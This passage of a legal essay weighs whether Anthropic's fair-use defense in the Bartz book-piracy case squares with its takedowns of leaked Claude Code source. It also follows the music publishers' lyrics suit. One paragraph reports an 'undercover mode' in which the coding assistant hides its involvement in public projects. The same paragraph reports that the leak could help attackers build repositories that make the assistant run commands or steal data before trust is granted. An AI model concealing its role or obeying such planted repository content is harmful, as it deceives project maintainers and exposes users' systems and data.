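Anthropic told investors much the same in October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It warns there that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to AI training. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, reads the filing as defending how the company acquired its training data as well as how it used the data. If that reading is right, Anthropic still defends the part of its case that Ball finds hardest to reconcile with the takedowns.

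Anthropic's silence on the charge itself is weak evidence of anything, because a company with copyright suits pending has good reason to avoid statements its opponents could quote in court.

Anthropic's comparison with human readers still allows a rough check on its consistency. If Claude may absorb what it reads, a programmer may read the leaked code to learn how the harness works. Anthropic has aimed its published notices at people who posted its code or built a product from it, not at people who only read it, so the company has so far acted in line with its argument. The comparison doesn't help anyone who posted the whole program, because a person who has absorbed a novel's themes still may not hand out copies of the novel.

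### Freire's case that the positions are compatible

The fullest legal reply is Freire's article for the law firm Dykema, which Mondaq republished. Freire writes that it is "not formally inconsistent" for AI companies to claim fair use in training and copyright in their own AI-assisted outputs, and gives two reasons. People often cite the article in support of the charge, and the preceding sentence in it does read that way. There, Freire writes that AI companies invoke fair use when they train on other people's works, "yet turn to copyright when their own AI-assisted outputs are copied."

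One reply is that whether the law protects a work at all (copyrightability) is a separate question from whether someone may copy a protected work without permission (fair use). Anthropic can therefore say that Claude Code and the authors' books are all copyrighted, and that its copying of the books was fair use. This is correct, and it answers part of galratner's list of four incompatible wishes. It doesn't answer Ball, who compares two acts of copying and takes the copyright in the books for granted.

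Freire's other, more important reason is that training a model "is not the same as copying leaked source code to recreate ..." He supports this by applying the four fair-use factors to the mirrors and to Claw-Code, the Python rewrite. He argues from Anthropic's side, and some of the factors are less clear-cut than he suggests.

Freire says people mirrored or closely rewrote the code to reproduce a competing product, not to criticize, study or comment on it. That is true of some copies, but other people wanted the code to look for security flaws, and judges assess each use separately. Freire also calls the copying commercial, although Claw-Code is open source and free to use. Jenkins considers it uncertain whether the project's open-source aims outweigh its effect on Anthropic's subscriptions.

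Freire thinks the second factor, the nature of the work, favors Anthropic because the code was unpublished. Courts do give authors extra control over the first publication of their work, but under the statute, unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use. The Innovation Attorney also raises the possibility that the leak was itself the first publication, in which case the code may no longer have counted as unpublished. Freire also doesn't mention that much of a program is functional, which favors the copiers.

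Freire says the copiers took effectively the entire codebase. That is beyond dispute for the mirrors, but accounts of Claw-Code differ. Freire writes that a developer used an AI tool to translate all of the code into Python, whereas Jenkins reports that the developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core architecture "from scratch." A complete translation would take far more of Anthropic's expression than a new program with a similar design.

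On market harm, Freire argues that copies and close rewrites let rivals skip the time and expense of developing such a system. This argument does not distinguish between two kinds of loss. Anthropic may lose customers to a copy of its program, which is the sort of harm copyright is meant to prevent. It may also lose its lead because competitors have learned its methods, but that loss should count for little because copyright does not protect methods.

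Freire concludes that a fair-use defense "may well fail" on these facts. This is convincing for the mirrors, since someone who posts the complete program adds nothing and offers the public the same product. Freire accepts that a takedown of the rewrite, Claw-Code, would be "more legally complex" and would depend on whether Anthropic could show that the developer had copied protected expression and not just functions.

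#### "Never lawfully released"

Freire adds that the leak weakens the copiers' defense because the code was "never lawfully released to the public," unlike works that an AI company has lawfully acquired for training. He does not claim that the leak makes every later use unlawful.

The phrase does not quite fit, because Anthropic accidentally released the code itself on a public registry. The Innovation Attorney points out that the file had no access control or confidentiality notice, and that people downloaded it through the same channel as the product. That analysis concerns trade secrets and computer-hacking law, and an innocent download does not give anyone the right to republish the program. Still, the first people to download the code got it from its owner, while Anthropic got its LibGen books from a pirate site.

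This causes a bigger problem for Freire's reply. If a bad source weakens the case for copying Claude Code, it should also weaken the case for copying pirated books. Freire avoids the difficulty by comparing the leak only with training on lawfully acquired works, which include the books Anthropic bought and scanned but not the millions it pirated. He therefore shows that Anthropic can consistently defend its training on purchased books and take down mirrors of its code, but not that it can also ask a court to disregard the piracy, which is what Ball objects to.

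The authors' case did not settle that point, because it ended in an agreement in which Anthropic, as Ball notes, did not admit wrongdoing.

Anthropic's position would be more consistent if it dropped Freire's argument about the leak. It could then apply to the leak what it argued about the books, that the source of a copy is irrelevant. The mirrors would still probably fail as fair use, because the people who posted them took the whole program and gave it away for its original purpose, so Anthropic could still have them removed. It would still have difficulty if it sued a rival that had privately trained a model on the code.

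### Plaintiff in one case, defendant in another

Another reply is that companies often enforce copyright in one dispute and resist it in the next. Ball states this most clearly, conceding the point before making his criticism. No lawyer or legal scholar appears to have developed this reply for the leak. *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* (2026), a post on the legal scholar's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, comes close by saying that Anthropic sent its notices "not surprisingly." But it then turns to whether AI-written code can be copyrighted at all, and does not discuss the fair-use defense. The Innovation Attorney asks how the company's claim to the code might affect the suits against it, but does not answer.

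Companies do take different positions on fair use depending on whether they are suing or being sued, as Sony has. In 1976 film studios sued Sony because customers were taping television programs on its Betamax video recorder. Sony argued that taping a program at home to watch later was fair use, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed. About fifteen years later, in the *Connectix* case, Sony's games business sued a rival for copying the PlayStation's software to study it, and lost to a fair-use defense. Sony's music publishing business is now suing Anthropic.

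Courts tolerate this because they decide each case on its own facts. Judicial estoppel can stop a party from winning with one position and then taking a clearly inconsistent one in a later case, but it would be hard to use against Anthropic. The company's argument that piracy should not matter did not persuade Judge Alsup, so the doctrine would not bind Anthropic to it. He did accept that training on books was transformative, but that does not clearly conflict with a claim against someone who posts an entire program.

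Sometimes a company on both sides of copyright does behave badly. In his essay on the leak, Doctorow recalls that the media company Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 over clips that users had uploaded. Viacom admitted in court that its marketing departments had also uploaded clips, after degrading them to look like pirate copies. According to Doctorow, its lawyers sometimes mistakenly demanded that YouTube remove those too.

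Pointing out that a practice is common does not excuse it. Sony could defend its two positions by explaining how taping a broadcast for later differs from copying a console's software to build a rival to it. Anthropic needs a similar explanation, and Freire's article supplies most of one. The reply also does little to answer the moral accusation. If many companies want strong copyright for themselves and weak copyright for others, the double standard is widespread, and Anthropic still holds it.

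### Blaming the takedowns

Doctorow accepts that there is a conflict but thinks the fault lies in the takedowns. "Of course I see the irony," he writes in an April 2, 2026 essay on Pluralistic. He says his objection to Anthropic "isn't copyright" but AI companies' enthusiasm for replacing workers, what he regards as a fraudulent investment bubble, and the use of their products for surveillance and killing.

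Doctorow also rejects the main argument against training. As he describes it, media companies claim that it is infringement to make a "transient copy" of a work, analyze it and publish the analysis. He thinks people should be free to do all of that, and he treats an AI model as one such published analysis. On this view, Anthropic's fair-use defense of training is sound, and the company should not have tried to suppress its leaked code.

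Doctorow objects to the takedown procedure because websites have so much reason to comply that even worthless notices often work. He gives the example of Eliminalia, a firm that cleans up its clients' reputations. It copied unflattering news articles onto its own websites, gave the copies earlier dates than the originals, and told search engines that the originals infringed. Once the originals had disappeared from the search results, the firm deleted its copies.

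Jenkins makes a milder version of the complaint, that the procedure presumes infringement without a judge looking at the facts. Jenkins mentions a proposal from software developers that anyone who sends a notice should have to pay a refundable deposit. This might have made Anthropic check its list of forks more carefully, though the deposit would have to be large to matter to a company of its size.

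Doctorow also thinks the public gained from the leak. The code did contain things users might want to know, such as instructions for an undercover mode in which Claude Code contributes to public software projects without revealing its involvement. According to The Innovation Attorney, security researchers noted that the leaked code could help an attacker build a repository that makes the assistant run commands or steal data before the user has agreed to trust that repository. Publishing such details helps attackers as well as users trying to protect themselves, but independent experts can't check a tool for flaws if they can't see how it works.

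This is a good argument for letting people discuss and quote the code, but a weaker one for leaving the whole program on GitHub. A researcher can usually explain a flaw with a short extract, although others may need more of the code to confirm it. Doctorow's comparison with Diebold, the voting-machine maker, has a similar limit. Diebold was trying to hide embarrassing memos it had never meant to sell, whereas Claude Code is a commercial product, and Anthropic could lose customers to a free copy.

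Doctorow's account of training also omits the permanent collection Anthropic kept. A copy that exists only while software analyzes it may be transient, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company wanted a central library of "all the books in the world" to keep "forever." Doctorow mentions Anthropic's claim that it may knowingly download infringing works as part of the irony, but he does not defend it.

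The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) combines the same two positions. In a brief filed in the music publishers' case, it argues that training and using generative AI serves the purposes of copyright, and that those purposes go beyond encouraging new works by human authors. It also gave free legal help to the people who fought Diebold's takedowns. Anthropic's alleged inconsistency does not apply to the foundation, which wants copyright to be less restrictive in both situations. But its support for AI training does not extend to Anthropic's use of takedowns, and a company that sells software is unlikely to adopt all of the foundation's views on copyright.

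Rights-holders would instead resolve the conflict by letting Anthropic keep its copyright claim and rejecting its fair-use defense. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026) describes "a brazen campaign of illegally torrenting, scraping, and downloading copyrighted works," including "Eye of the Tiger" and "All I Want for Christmas Is You." The publishers regard the copying as theft, regardless of Anthropic's new use for the songs.

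Doctorow replies to rights-holders that they mostly want to be paid for AI and to control it. He points out that *The New York Times* is suing over AI while licensing its writers' work to train an AI model. He may be right about their motives, but a newspaper doesn't contradict itself by selling a license to one company and suing another that never asked for one.

Anthropic can be consistent without accepting either remedy, because copyright law could allow training and still forbid posting someone else's program. The pirated library is harder to defend. Freire limits his comparison to lawfully acquired works and Doctorow defends only the analysis of texts, so neither gives a court a reason to overlook where Anthropic got the books.

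## Does it matter how the copy was obtained?

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic's lawyers gave the court reasons to overlook the source of the books. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought that suit in August 2024. Ball's charge depends on what the company said in it.

### Two ways of getting the same books

Anthropic started collecting pirated books within weeks of its founding. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated, in January or February 2021. Later downloads from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror brought the total to more than seven million copies. They included six of the nine books that Bartz, Graeber and Johnson sued over.

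Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons," but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find books by a safer route. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses and then, according to the judge, let the conversations lapse. Anthropic says it explored licensing broadly and found that publishers could offer far too few books.

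Turvey's team then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic bought and scanned all nine of the authors' books this way. It also had pirated files of six of them, so the judge could compare the two sources for the same company and the same books.

### What Anthropic argued about sources

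In March 2025 Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a judge's decision without a trial when the facts are not in real dispute. In its motion, Anthropic accused the authors suing it of trying to "reduce this case to accusations" about pirated works and illegal websites. It wrote that "such arguments have no place in fair use analysis" and added, "What matters is what Anthropic did with those books."

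Anthropic returned to the point when it discussed bad faith, meaning a copier's knowledge that it is behaving improperly. It expected the authors to argue that a company cannot claim fair use if it gets its training data from shadow libraries such as LibGen. "The law does not support any version of that argument," it wrote, noting that the Supreme Court had twice doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use at all.

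Ball relied on the judge's description of this argument, and Anthropic's own words support his reading. Nothing in the passage limits the argument to books or to AI companies. But Anthropic told the court to look at what the company did with the books. It did not claim that a good purpose excuses every copy. By its standard, someone who uses a work unlawfully has no defense, wherever the copy came from.

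Anthropic also relied on the authors' books being "published and indisputably widely available," which may not be true of its leaked code. It quoted an appeals court's explanation that copying a published work is more likely to be fair "because the first appearance of the artist's expression has already occurred." If the leaked code counts as unpublished, Anthropic can therefore ask for stronger protection for it without contradicting its brief.

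The book authors in *Bartz* responded that downloading pirated books was a separate use and could not be fair, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025).

At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer conceded that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Judge Alsup asked about someone who pirates a book to review it on Amazon. The lawyer replied that it would matter whether the person kept the copy afterwards and whether they had "dual purposes." Anthropic had kept millions of books, so the first test was a problem for its own defense.

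### Alsup's answers on training, scanning and piracy

Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025. Because Anthropic had asked to win without a trial, he had to accept the authors' version of any disputed facts. He judged the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately.

Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative." The authors had argued that training a model on their books was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup thought the comparison helped Anthropic. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He also stressed that the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their work.

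Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use too, though for a narrower reason than Anthropic had offered. The company had argued that scanning was part of training. Alsup's reason was that each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. The number of copies did not grow, and nobody outside the company received one. He contrasted this with Napster, the file-sharing service whose users passed millions of copies of songs to one another. Someone who buys a book does not have to explain why they are keeping it, so Anthropic could store these scans whether or not it trained on them.

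Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and that all four factors counted against it. He treated building a permanent library as a separate use because Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding never to train on them again, and hundreds of engineers could open them. The pirated library served the same purpose as one the company could have paid for, and each pirated file displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy." He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages. He wrote that buying a book later would not undo the earlier theft but might reduce what Anthropic owed.

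Alsup also wrote that "piracy of otherwise available copies is inherently, irredeemably infringing," even when the copier immediately uses them for a transformative purpose and then discards them. But he added that he "need not decide this case on that rule." Because the remark wasn't necessary to the result, it is dictum, and other judges are free to ignore it.

The remark left some doubt about what Alsup had decided on training. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concluded that he had not ruled on whether training on pirated works is fair use. Yet he approved the training copies as a group, knowing that Anthropic had made some of them from pirated files. On the most natural reading, he saw the download and the training as separate acts, so a company may owe damages for pirating a book even if its training on that book was lawful.

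Even Alsup did not think that obtaining a copy improperly makes every later use of it infringing. He wrote that he did not base his decision on Anthropic's bad faith, though a jury could consider it when setting damages.

He also set aside cases in which nobody could have bought a copy. In one, critics of a cult quoted from a training manual that trainees received only under confidentiality agreements. In another, a history book used drawings based on photographs whose owner would neither sell nor lend them. Anthropic could have bought the authors' books, and later did. Nobody can buy Claude Code's source code, so a person who copied it has an argument that Anthropic lacked.

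### The "sweeping rule"

Three weeks after the ruling, Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to let it appeal before any trial. Its motion sets out the company's position on sources more fully than the March brief.

Anthropic argued first that courts should judge all the copying by its ultimate purpose, without splitting it into steps. If training is the only use that counts, the company wrote, "it does not matter" whether it trained on the books immediately, discarded them afterwards, or used every one of them. It argued next that downloading from an unauthorized source "should play little if any role in the analysis." It gave several reasons:

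- The statute does not mention the source of a copy among the four factors.
- Every fair-use case involves copying without permission, so the lack of permission cannot by itself count against the copier.
- The Ninth Circuit had found fair use when a search engine copied images from websites that were themselves showing them without authorization.
- A court should not hold a stranger's piracy against a company that took no part in it.

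The last of these is the weakest. Anthropic made new copies when it downloaded the files, and the authors were suing over those, not the copies LibGen's operators had made. Alsup had already answered the point about the search engine, which came across pirated images while indexing the whole web. Anthropic went to pirate sites to get books it would otherwise have had to pay for.

Anthropic had stronger arguments about the facts. When the authors' lawyers asked Turvey whether building a research library was "one and the same" as training language models, he said yes. Alsup had quoted the phrase "general purpose" from an internal document, but it described a model, not a library. No evidence showed that any employee had read any of the books. A jury might have found these points persuasive, but they do not explain why the company kept books it had decided never to train on again.

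Alsup responded in August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), where he accused Anthropic of seeking a "sweeping rule," a charge he had not made in his June ruling. As he described it, the rule would let the company pirate everything it wanted and keep it indefinitely "so long as any part of the trove was further copied" for training.

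His main objection came from the third fair-use factor, which compares how much someone copied with how much their purpose required. Many of the pirated books had never been used to train any model. He wrote that a copier who claims fair use has to show how much it used and for what, and Anthropic had still not told the court which books it had trained on. He added that the proposed rule conflicted with what the company's lawyer had said at the hearing about keeping copies and having dual purposes.

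Alsup called Anthropic's position "sweeping," which is mostly fair, since the company had said that it made no difference whether every book ended up in training. But he left out a limit Anthropic had accepted in a footnote, which was that a court should judge the use separately if its employees began borrowing the stored books to read.

On August 12, Alsup refused to allow the early appeal, according to Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. That left Anthropic facing a trial on December 1, 2025.

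### The settlement

The parties settled for $1.5 billion before trial. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. He has since retired, and his successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, granted final approval on July 20, 2026. According to AP (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them.

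Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that the judge overruled all 53 objections, including some that the settlement was too small. The owners of 1,802 works opted out and can still sue on their own. Several people have appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

As Ball noted, Anthropic did not admit wrongdoing. The size of the payment is weak evidence of who was right on the law, because the company had strong reasons to avoid a trial even if it thought it would probably win. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for 482,000 books would have exceeded $72 billion. Anthropic had already told the court that a heavy loss could require an appeal bond large enough to destroy the company.

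The settlement also prevented an appeals court from reviewing Alsup's reasoning in this case. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent. Alsup's June order still stands, but other trial judges do not have to follow it.

### A second judge disagrees

On June 25, 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different view in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had downloaded some of the same collections as Anthropic, including Books3 and LibGen. Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had produced too little evidence of market harm.

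The authors had also argued that Meta could not claim fair use because it had started from pirated copies. Chhabria replied that this "begs the question," since a fair-use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He refused to judge the downloads apart from the training that followed. He also considered it reasonable for Meta to copy books just to see whether they would make good training data, even though it never trained on some of them.

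Anthropic relied heavily on this decision in its July motion, and Chhabria's reasoning comes close to the rule it wanted. But he did not treat the source of the books as irrelevant. He noted that the authors had no evidence that Meta's downloads had "propped up these libraries or perpetuated their unlawful activities," which suggests such evidence could have counted against Meta. He also described the law on bad faith as "in flux," and he did not consider whether Meta had kept the books after training on them, which was a large part of Anthropic's problem.

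The music publishers now suing Anthropic may have the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. If they can prove that Anthropic uploaded pirated books through BitTorrent, they could argue that it helped keep the pirate libraries running, which would hurt its fair-use defense even under Chhabria's approach.

Lawyers were still arguing about fair use in August 2026, when EFF (2026) filed a brief in the *Mosaic* litigation, another copyright suit over training language models. The brief cited *Bartz*, among other cases.

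### Stolen manuscripts and unpublished code

The Supreme Court dealt with a leaked work in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt from former president Gerald Ford's memoir before the book came out. Someone gave the manuscript to a rival magazine, *The Nation*, without permission. *The Nation* rushed out an article that quoted about 300 words, mostly from the passages on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time* then canceled its excerpt and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

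The court held that the article was not fair use even though it quoted very little of a long book. It mattered greatly to the justices that Ford had not yet published the memoir, because authors normally have the right to decide when and in what form their work first appears. The justices also counted *The Nation*'s knowing use of a "purloined" manuscript against it, and remarked that fair use presupposes good faith.

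Later decisions have weakened the part about good faith. The Supreme Court questioned it in 1994 and again in 2021, when it repeated the remark that copyright "is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved." Anthropic quoted that line in its July motion, so the company would have a hard time accusing someone who copied its code of exploiting stolen property.

The part about unpublished works has lasted better, and Alsup repeated it in his June order. Anthropic could use it only if code its owner released by mistake still counts as unpublished.

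US copyright law defines publication as distributing copies to the public by sale or other transfer of ownership, or by rental, lease or lending. The definition does not mention intent. Anthropic deliberately put the Claude Code package, which contained the source map, on a public registry. On a literal reading, it therefore published the code, although lawyers might dispute whether a free download under a license transfers ownership of the copy. However, *Harper & Row* protects an author's choice about how a work first appears, and Anthropic chose to release only the processed program and included the source code by accident.

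A judge who focuses on the purpose of the rule might well side with Anthropic, but its case would still be weaker than the one Ford's publisher had. *The Nation* published before *Time* could and ruined the sale of the excerpt, whereas Anthropic does not seem to have planned any publication of the source code that copying could harm. A company that downloaded the code weeks later could also use the explanation Anthropic quoted in its March brief, since the code had already appeared by then. This factor rarely decides a dispute, and Anthropic's own brief cites the Ninth Circuit for the view that it "typically has not been terribly significant."

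### One leaked program, three uses

Some complaints about the leaked code would conflict with what Anthropic told the court. Suppose a rival software company downloads Claude Code's source from a mirror on GitHub, knowing it had leaked. The rival might repost the code, train a model on it, or store it for later.

| What the rival does | Under Anthropic's proposed rule | Under Alsup's reasoning | Would a claim by Anthropic conflict with its court filings? |
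|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts the whole program | Probably not fair use | Probably not fair use | No |
| Trains a model on it | Probably fair use, including the download | Training probably fair use; download judged separately | Yes, if the claim rests on the leak; no, if it rests on competition |
| Stores it for later | Probably fair use if the purpose is future training | Probably not fair use | Yes, if the rival is keeping it for training; no, if its engineers are using it as a manual |

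Reposting is the easy case. Under Anthropic's rule, a bad source is excusable only when the final use is transformative, and giving away the whole program is not. Judge Alsup, who ruled against Anthropic, would probably reach the same result, because his objection to Napster was that copies went to strangers. Anthropic's takedowns of mirrors are therefore consistent with both its own rule and his reasoning.

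Anthropic would have a harder case if the rival added the leaked code to a huge collection of other text and trained a general-purpose model on all of it. By the argument Anthropic made in defense of its own conduct, the download would be only a step towards a transformative use, and the source of the copy would hardly matter. If Anthropic sued and relied on the fact that the code was leaked, the rival could quote that argument from Anthropic's brief.

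Anthropic would have a better argument if the rival had trained a model specifically to build a competing coding assistant. A judge rejected the fair-use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had copied a competitor's summaries of legal decisions to create a rival research tool. In its March brief, Anthropic distinguished that case by saying that Claude does not compete with books. It could consistently argue that its own rival is more like Ross than like Anthropic.

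Under Alsup's approach, the rival's training would probably be lawful, but Anthropic could still sue over the download, though it wouldn't be certain to win. Alsup's harshest remark was about copies that people could have obtained lawfully, and Claude Code's source code was never for sale. That helps the rival, but it also helps Anthropic under *Harper & Row*, because an owner's decision not to publish deserves respect.

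A suit over storage would contradict Anthropic's filings most directly, because Anthropic itself kept pirated copies for possible later use. In its July motion, the company defended this practice by explaining that developers may store raw data until better ways of processing it appear, or to compare old and new training methods. A rival AI company could give the same explanation for keeping Claude Code.

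It could not do so if its engineers were opening the files to see how Anthropic had solved a problem. Anthropic's footnote about employees borrowing books covers that situation, so Anthropic could ask a court to judge the engineers' use separately. The engineers might still have a defense, since courts have sometimes allowed programmers to copy a rival's code to study it.

Alsup would be harder on the rival that only stores the code. He wrote of Anthropic's library that when someone collects works in case they prove useful, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much." His point about lost sales applies less to code that nobody can buy, but the rival would still have taken an entire program without being able to say why it needed it.

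If the rival had downloaded the code from npm instead of a mirror, all three results would shift slightly in its favor, because Anthropic itself would have supplied the copy.

Anthropic lost on the pirated library and paid $1.5 billion, so it could reasonably ask courts to hold its competitors to the same rule. But that would resolve the conflict between its positions only if it stopped arguing against the rule, and in August 2026, after the settlement, it was still defending its copying of Daniel Gilbert's book.

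## Does the use compete with the original?

Anthropic's defenders can also distinguish the two disputes regardless of how the copies were obtained. They argue that a mirror of Claude Code can replace Claude Code, but a language model trained on a novel does not replace the novel. Freire's defense depends heavily on this difference, and Anthropic told the court in *Bartz* that Claude does not compete with books. Judges assess such claims mainly under the fourth fair-use factor, market harm.

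Courts don't count every lost sale against fair use. A cruel parody may put people off the original song, but the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that copyright does not protect owners from that loss. In the *Connectix* case, Sony stood to lose console sales to Connectix's program, which played PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The Ninth Circuit sided with Connectix because Sony had no right to monopolize the market for devices that play its games. Copyright Law Professors (2026), a brief that Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet filed in support of Anthropic, cites both cases to argue that a loss matters only if it comes from the protected part of a work.

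### Can new works damage the market for old ones?

The rule is harder to apply to generative AI, because a company may copy millions of books to build a model that writes different ones. In their June 2025 rulings, Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about how to treat this.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria considered several ways training might hurt an author. The model might reproduce the author's book, but nobody had gotten Meta's Llama models to produce more than about 50 words from any of the books in the case. The author might also lose the fee an AI company would have paid to train on the book. Chhabria refused to count that loss. He thought the argument for it was circular, since an owner can always say that an unlicensed copier should have bought a license.

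Chhabria took another possibility, which he called market dilution, far more seriously. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can produce new ones almost instantly and at almost no cost. If readers buy those instead, human novelists lose sales, even though none of the new books copies a sentence from theirs. He thought a famous novelist would probably keep her readers, while an unknown one might never get noticed. He expected market dilution to defeat many AI companies' fair-use defenses, but Meta won because the authors suing it had barely raised the argument and had no useful evidence for it.

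Alsup had already rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, and wrote that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria replied in his own ruling that teaching children is nothing like selling a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

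Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagree about what has to cause the harm. For Chhabria, it is enough that the company copied protected books and that the copying led to a flood of competing works. Alsup regarded the competition as lawful if the new works themselves contain nothing protected. The copyright law professors agree with Alsup. They argue that nobody can own a genre, that the parties in *Kadrey* had not briefed Chhabria's theory, and that penalizing people's lawful new songs because they used AI to write them would violate the First Amendment.

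The professors' point about genres doesn't fully answer Chhabria, because the authors were complaining about copies of whole books, not imitations of their style. *Sega v. Accolade* is a bigger obstacle for him. Accolade copied Sega's programs as a step towards making its own games, and the Ninth Circuit welcomed those games as the kind of creative growth that copyright should encourage. Supporters of Chhabria's theory therefore have to argue that the speed and volume of AI output make a legal difference. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted the theory in its 2025 report on AI training, but conceded that it was "uncharted territory."

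### The fight over song lyrics

The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO have tried to supply the evidence that was missing from *Kadrey*. Their 2023 lawsuit now covers the lyrics of 499 songs. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on March 23, asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed all 499, and that fair use excuses neither the training nor Claude's output.

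The publishers claim that Anthropic harms them in three markets. They say Claude competes directly with licensed sources of lyrics by giving customers the words of existing songs on request. Claude also writes "new" lyrics, which they say dilute the market for songs written by people. Finally, they say Anthropic undercuts the market for AI training licenses by copying for free, and that they have already made licensing deals with many companies.

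The copies of existing lyrics set this case apart. The publishers point out that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed no infringing output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). They also say Anthropic's internal records prove that it trained Claude on lyrics so that the model could answer requests for them. They quote Dario Amodei's admission that AI models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal. The admission helps the publishers' case on the outputs, but it does not show whether the training was lawful.

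Anthropic filed its own motion for summary judgment on April 20, six days after Ball's and Freire's articles came out. It argues that it gathered the lyrics as part of a huge collection of web text, and that training on them was transformative. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's answers on each of the three markets.

On the existing lyrics, Anthropic says that the person who prompts Claude is the one who infringes, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. The night before Anthropic filed, the publishers dropped their claims that the company was liable for its users' infringement, so they need Judge Lee to find that Anthropic itself makes the copies. The point about the agents bears more directly on market harm, because an investigator collecting evidence would not have bought a songbook instead.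 The publishers would have a much stronger case if they could show that many ordinary customers got lyrics this way. Anthropic also says it has long used guardrails on Claude, while the publishers say it added them only after they sued.

Against the dilution claim, Anthropic quotes Universal's parent company, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue." That month, its publishing business was telling a court that AI lyrics flood the streaming services. This is awkward for Universal, much as the takedowns are awkward for Anthropic, but it doesn't defeat the claim. Losses can be too small to matter to such a large company's shareholders and still hurt songwriters, and the fourth factor covers future as well as present harm.

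Anthropic denies that the publishers can claim a market for AI training licenses. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that claim when authors made it. But the publishers can point to actual deals, which makes their argument less circular. In *Texaco*, an appeals court counted lost license fees partly because journal publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licenses. The Authors Guild and its allies make the licensing argument in their brief. The copyright law professors answer that nobody could license the enormous quantity of text a model needs. They may be right about the whole web, but the lyrics of a few large publishers would be much easier to license.

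PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers also argued in August that Anthropic had defeated its fair-use defense by saying it had no particular need for their lyrics. If the company could do without the lyrics, it is hard to see what justified copying them. Anthropic answered on September 8 that it needed essentially all the text publicly available on the web and had collected lyrics only as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a model may need a vast amount of text without needing any particular song. It is harder to explain why Anthropic could not have filtered out the lyrics.

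ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists two outside briefs supporting the publishers and four supporting Anthropic. Of those four, one is from law professors, one is from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and two are from technology industry groups. The list's author discloses having taken part in the law professors' brief.

### Judge Lee's hearings

Judge Lee heard a full day of argument on October 21, 2026. She appeared open to Anthropic's defense and said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that the hearing ended without a ruling.

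She was less patient on October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output in dispute. She does not appear to have ruled by early December.

A judge's remarks at a hearing don't reliably predict her decision, but her interest in categories makes sense. An exact lyric, a mash-up of several songs and a new song would affect the publishers' sales in different ways. Under *Warhol*, judges must consider each use separately, so she could approve the training and still rule against Anthropic on some outputs.

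The publishers have a second, larger lawsuit against Anthropic and Amodei, over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. On November 4 a federal judge in California dismissed claims against both but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

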